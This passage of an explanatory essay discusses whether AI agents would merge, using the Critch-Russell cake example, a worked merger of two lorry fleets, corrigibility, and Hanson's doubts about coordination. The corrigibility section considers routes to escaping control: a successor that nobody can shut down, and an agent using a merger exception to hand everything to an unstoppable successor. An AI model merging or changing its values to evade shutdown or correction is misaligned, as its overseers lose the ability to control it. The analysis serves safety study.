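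Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this in *Servant of Many Masters* with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

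The formula leads to this second policy. With starting weights of 0.5 each, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05. Giving Alice everything then scores 13.5 (0.45 × 30), while cutting the cake in half scores 10. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob an expected 27. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ would always be equal, and the weighted sum that Dai first proposed would be enough. The economist John Harsanyi had already proved a version of that result.

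The two AIs' successor could handle the safe the same way, by trying both guesses and using the contents for the goal of whichever AI was right. Each AI would then expect 2.7, as much as it would alone, so the safe would no longer be a reason to stay separate.

The weights can change a lot. Suppose the fleets merge with equal weights. Before the merger, the importer's agent gave a certain bridge a 60% chance of closing each week, and the furniture maker's agent gave it 50%. If the bridge closes ten weeks in a row, the importer's weight becomes 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the furniture maker's. The importer's flowers then have 86% of the total weight. Both agents would have accepted this rule beforehand, because each expected its own predictions to be more accurate.

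Critch and Russell warn that such a deal helps only if the parties stay willing to keep it after the bets are settled. A merger helps meet this condition because the losing agent has already given up its lorries, though the furniture maker itself might still go to court.

Rational agents might also settle many disagreements before merging by sharing their evidence. Critch assumes that the agents have already learned all they want to from each other's views and still disagree. Dai suggested in 2019 that AIs would adopt decision procedures that still work after a merger, just as they would adopt ones that still work after self-modification. Either way, different beliefs change what the successor should be, but they would stop the merger only if the parties insisted on a successor with one averaged set of beliefs and fixed weights.

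### When a principal can switch its agent off

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai argued in 2019 that a corrigible agent seemingly couldn't merge with an agent that isn't corrigible, or one that answers to people in a different way. The importer's agent could have complete information about its counterpart and be offered good terms, but still lack the authority to accept them.

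The difficulty is who would control the successor:

| Who can shut down or change the successor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Only the importer | The furniture maker loses control of its fleet |
| Either company alone | Each can undo the compromise |
| Both companies acting together | Neither can correct a fault that the other likes |
| Nobody | Both agents have escaped their principals' control |

The companies could share the power to shut the successor down more easily than the power to change it. They could agree that either may stop the successor and take back its own lorries. But if the importer could also change the successor's goal, it could rewrite the compromise to favour flowers. The right to leave would also let each company threaten to do so whenever it wanted better terms. The arrangement would be closer to a joint venture than to a full merger.

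The human principals could approve the merger themselves, since companies merge regularly and their lawyers know how to divide control. But approval would take longer than the two agents need to check each other's objectives, and the principals might ask for different terms. They might also refuse because they can't check the successor's objectives as well as their agents can, even if checking is free for the agents.

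A badly written rule could block a merger even when the principals would have wanted it. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers an AI whose developers forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what it really cares about. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. The same rule would forbid a merger, since merging also changes an agent's values, but an exception for mergers would be much riskier because an agent that wanted to escape control could use it to hand everything to a successor that nobody can switch off.

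Agents that answer to the same person don't have this problem. Dai's follow-up, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, observes that copies of an AI that are all corrigible to one person could run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now, without merging utility functions. The importer could buy the furniture maker's fleet and put its own agent in charge of both.

Dai also concluded that if merging gives agents a large advantage, agents that can't merge will fall behind, so a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. The risk of falling behind puts pressure on principals to give up control, but corrigibility still stops agents from merging on their own authority. If both principals consent, corrigibility delays the merger and changes its terms.

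### Shared values may not be enough

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that coordination depends on many things besides values, and that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. The forum post *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* quotes him as finding it implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system.

Suppose both fleets' agents want exactly the same thing, and both hear that a lorry has broken down. One replacement is enough. If they can't talk in time and each sends one with probability one half, they send exactly one only half the time, and otherwise send two or none. Reading each other's objectives wouldn't help, because each already knows the other wants the lorry replaced.

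Dai asked Hanson what the other factors were, since most of the coordination costs he saw in the real world seemed to come from differences in values. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* offers one answer. In one of its examples, people who make doilies know that buyers exist somewhere, and neither side wants to cheat the other, but they still have to find each other.

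Copies of a single mind might have similar trouble. A commenter on *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* imagined billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working on servers around the world, and asked what would happen if they decided they should be in charge. The post's author doubted that the copies would decide anything together, because even cooperating with a near-copy of yourself may not be easy. The author thought most of them would end up working for whichever people had made them or worked with them most closely.

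These could be reasons for two fleets to merge, because a single planner that hears about the breakdown sends only one lorry. But a large successor also runs on many machines, which have to keep each other informed. If each fleet has ten depots, there are 45 pairs of depots within each fleet, or 90 in total. A merger adds 100 pairs that link one fleet to the other, making 190. Not every pair needs constant contact, but planning across both fleets takes more communication than planning for each separately.

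Hanson's objection therefore mainly concerns how much a merger can gain. Two half-empty fleets that use the same roads would still have reason to merge, since the savings are large and easy to find. The objection is stronger against a single planner for every fleet in the world, which might have to let each depot make most of its own decisions and so lose much of its advantage over separate agents that trade.
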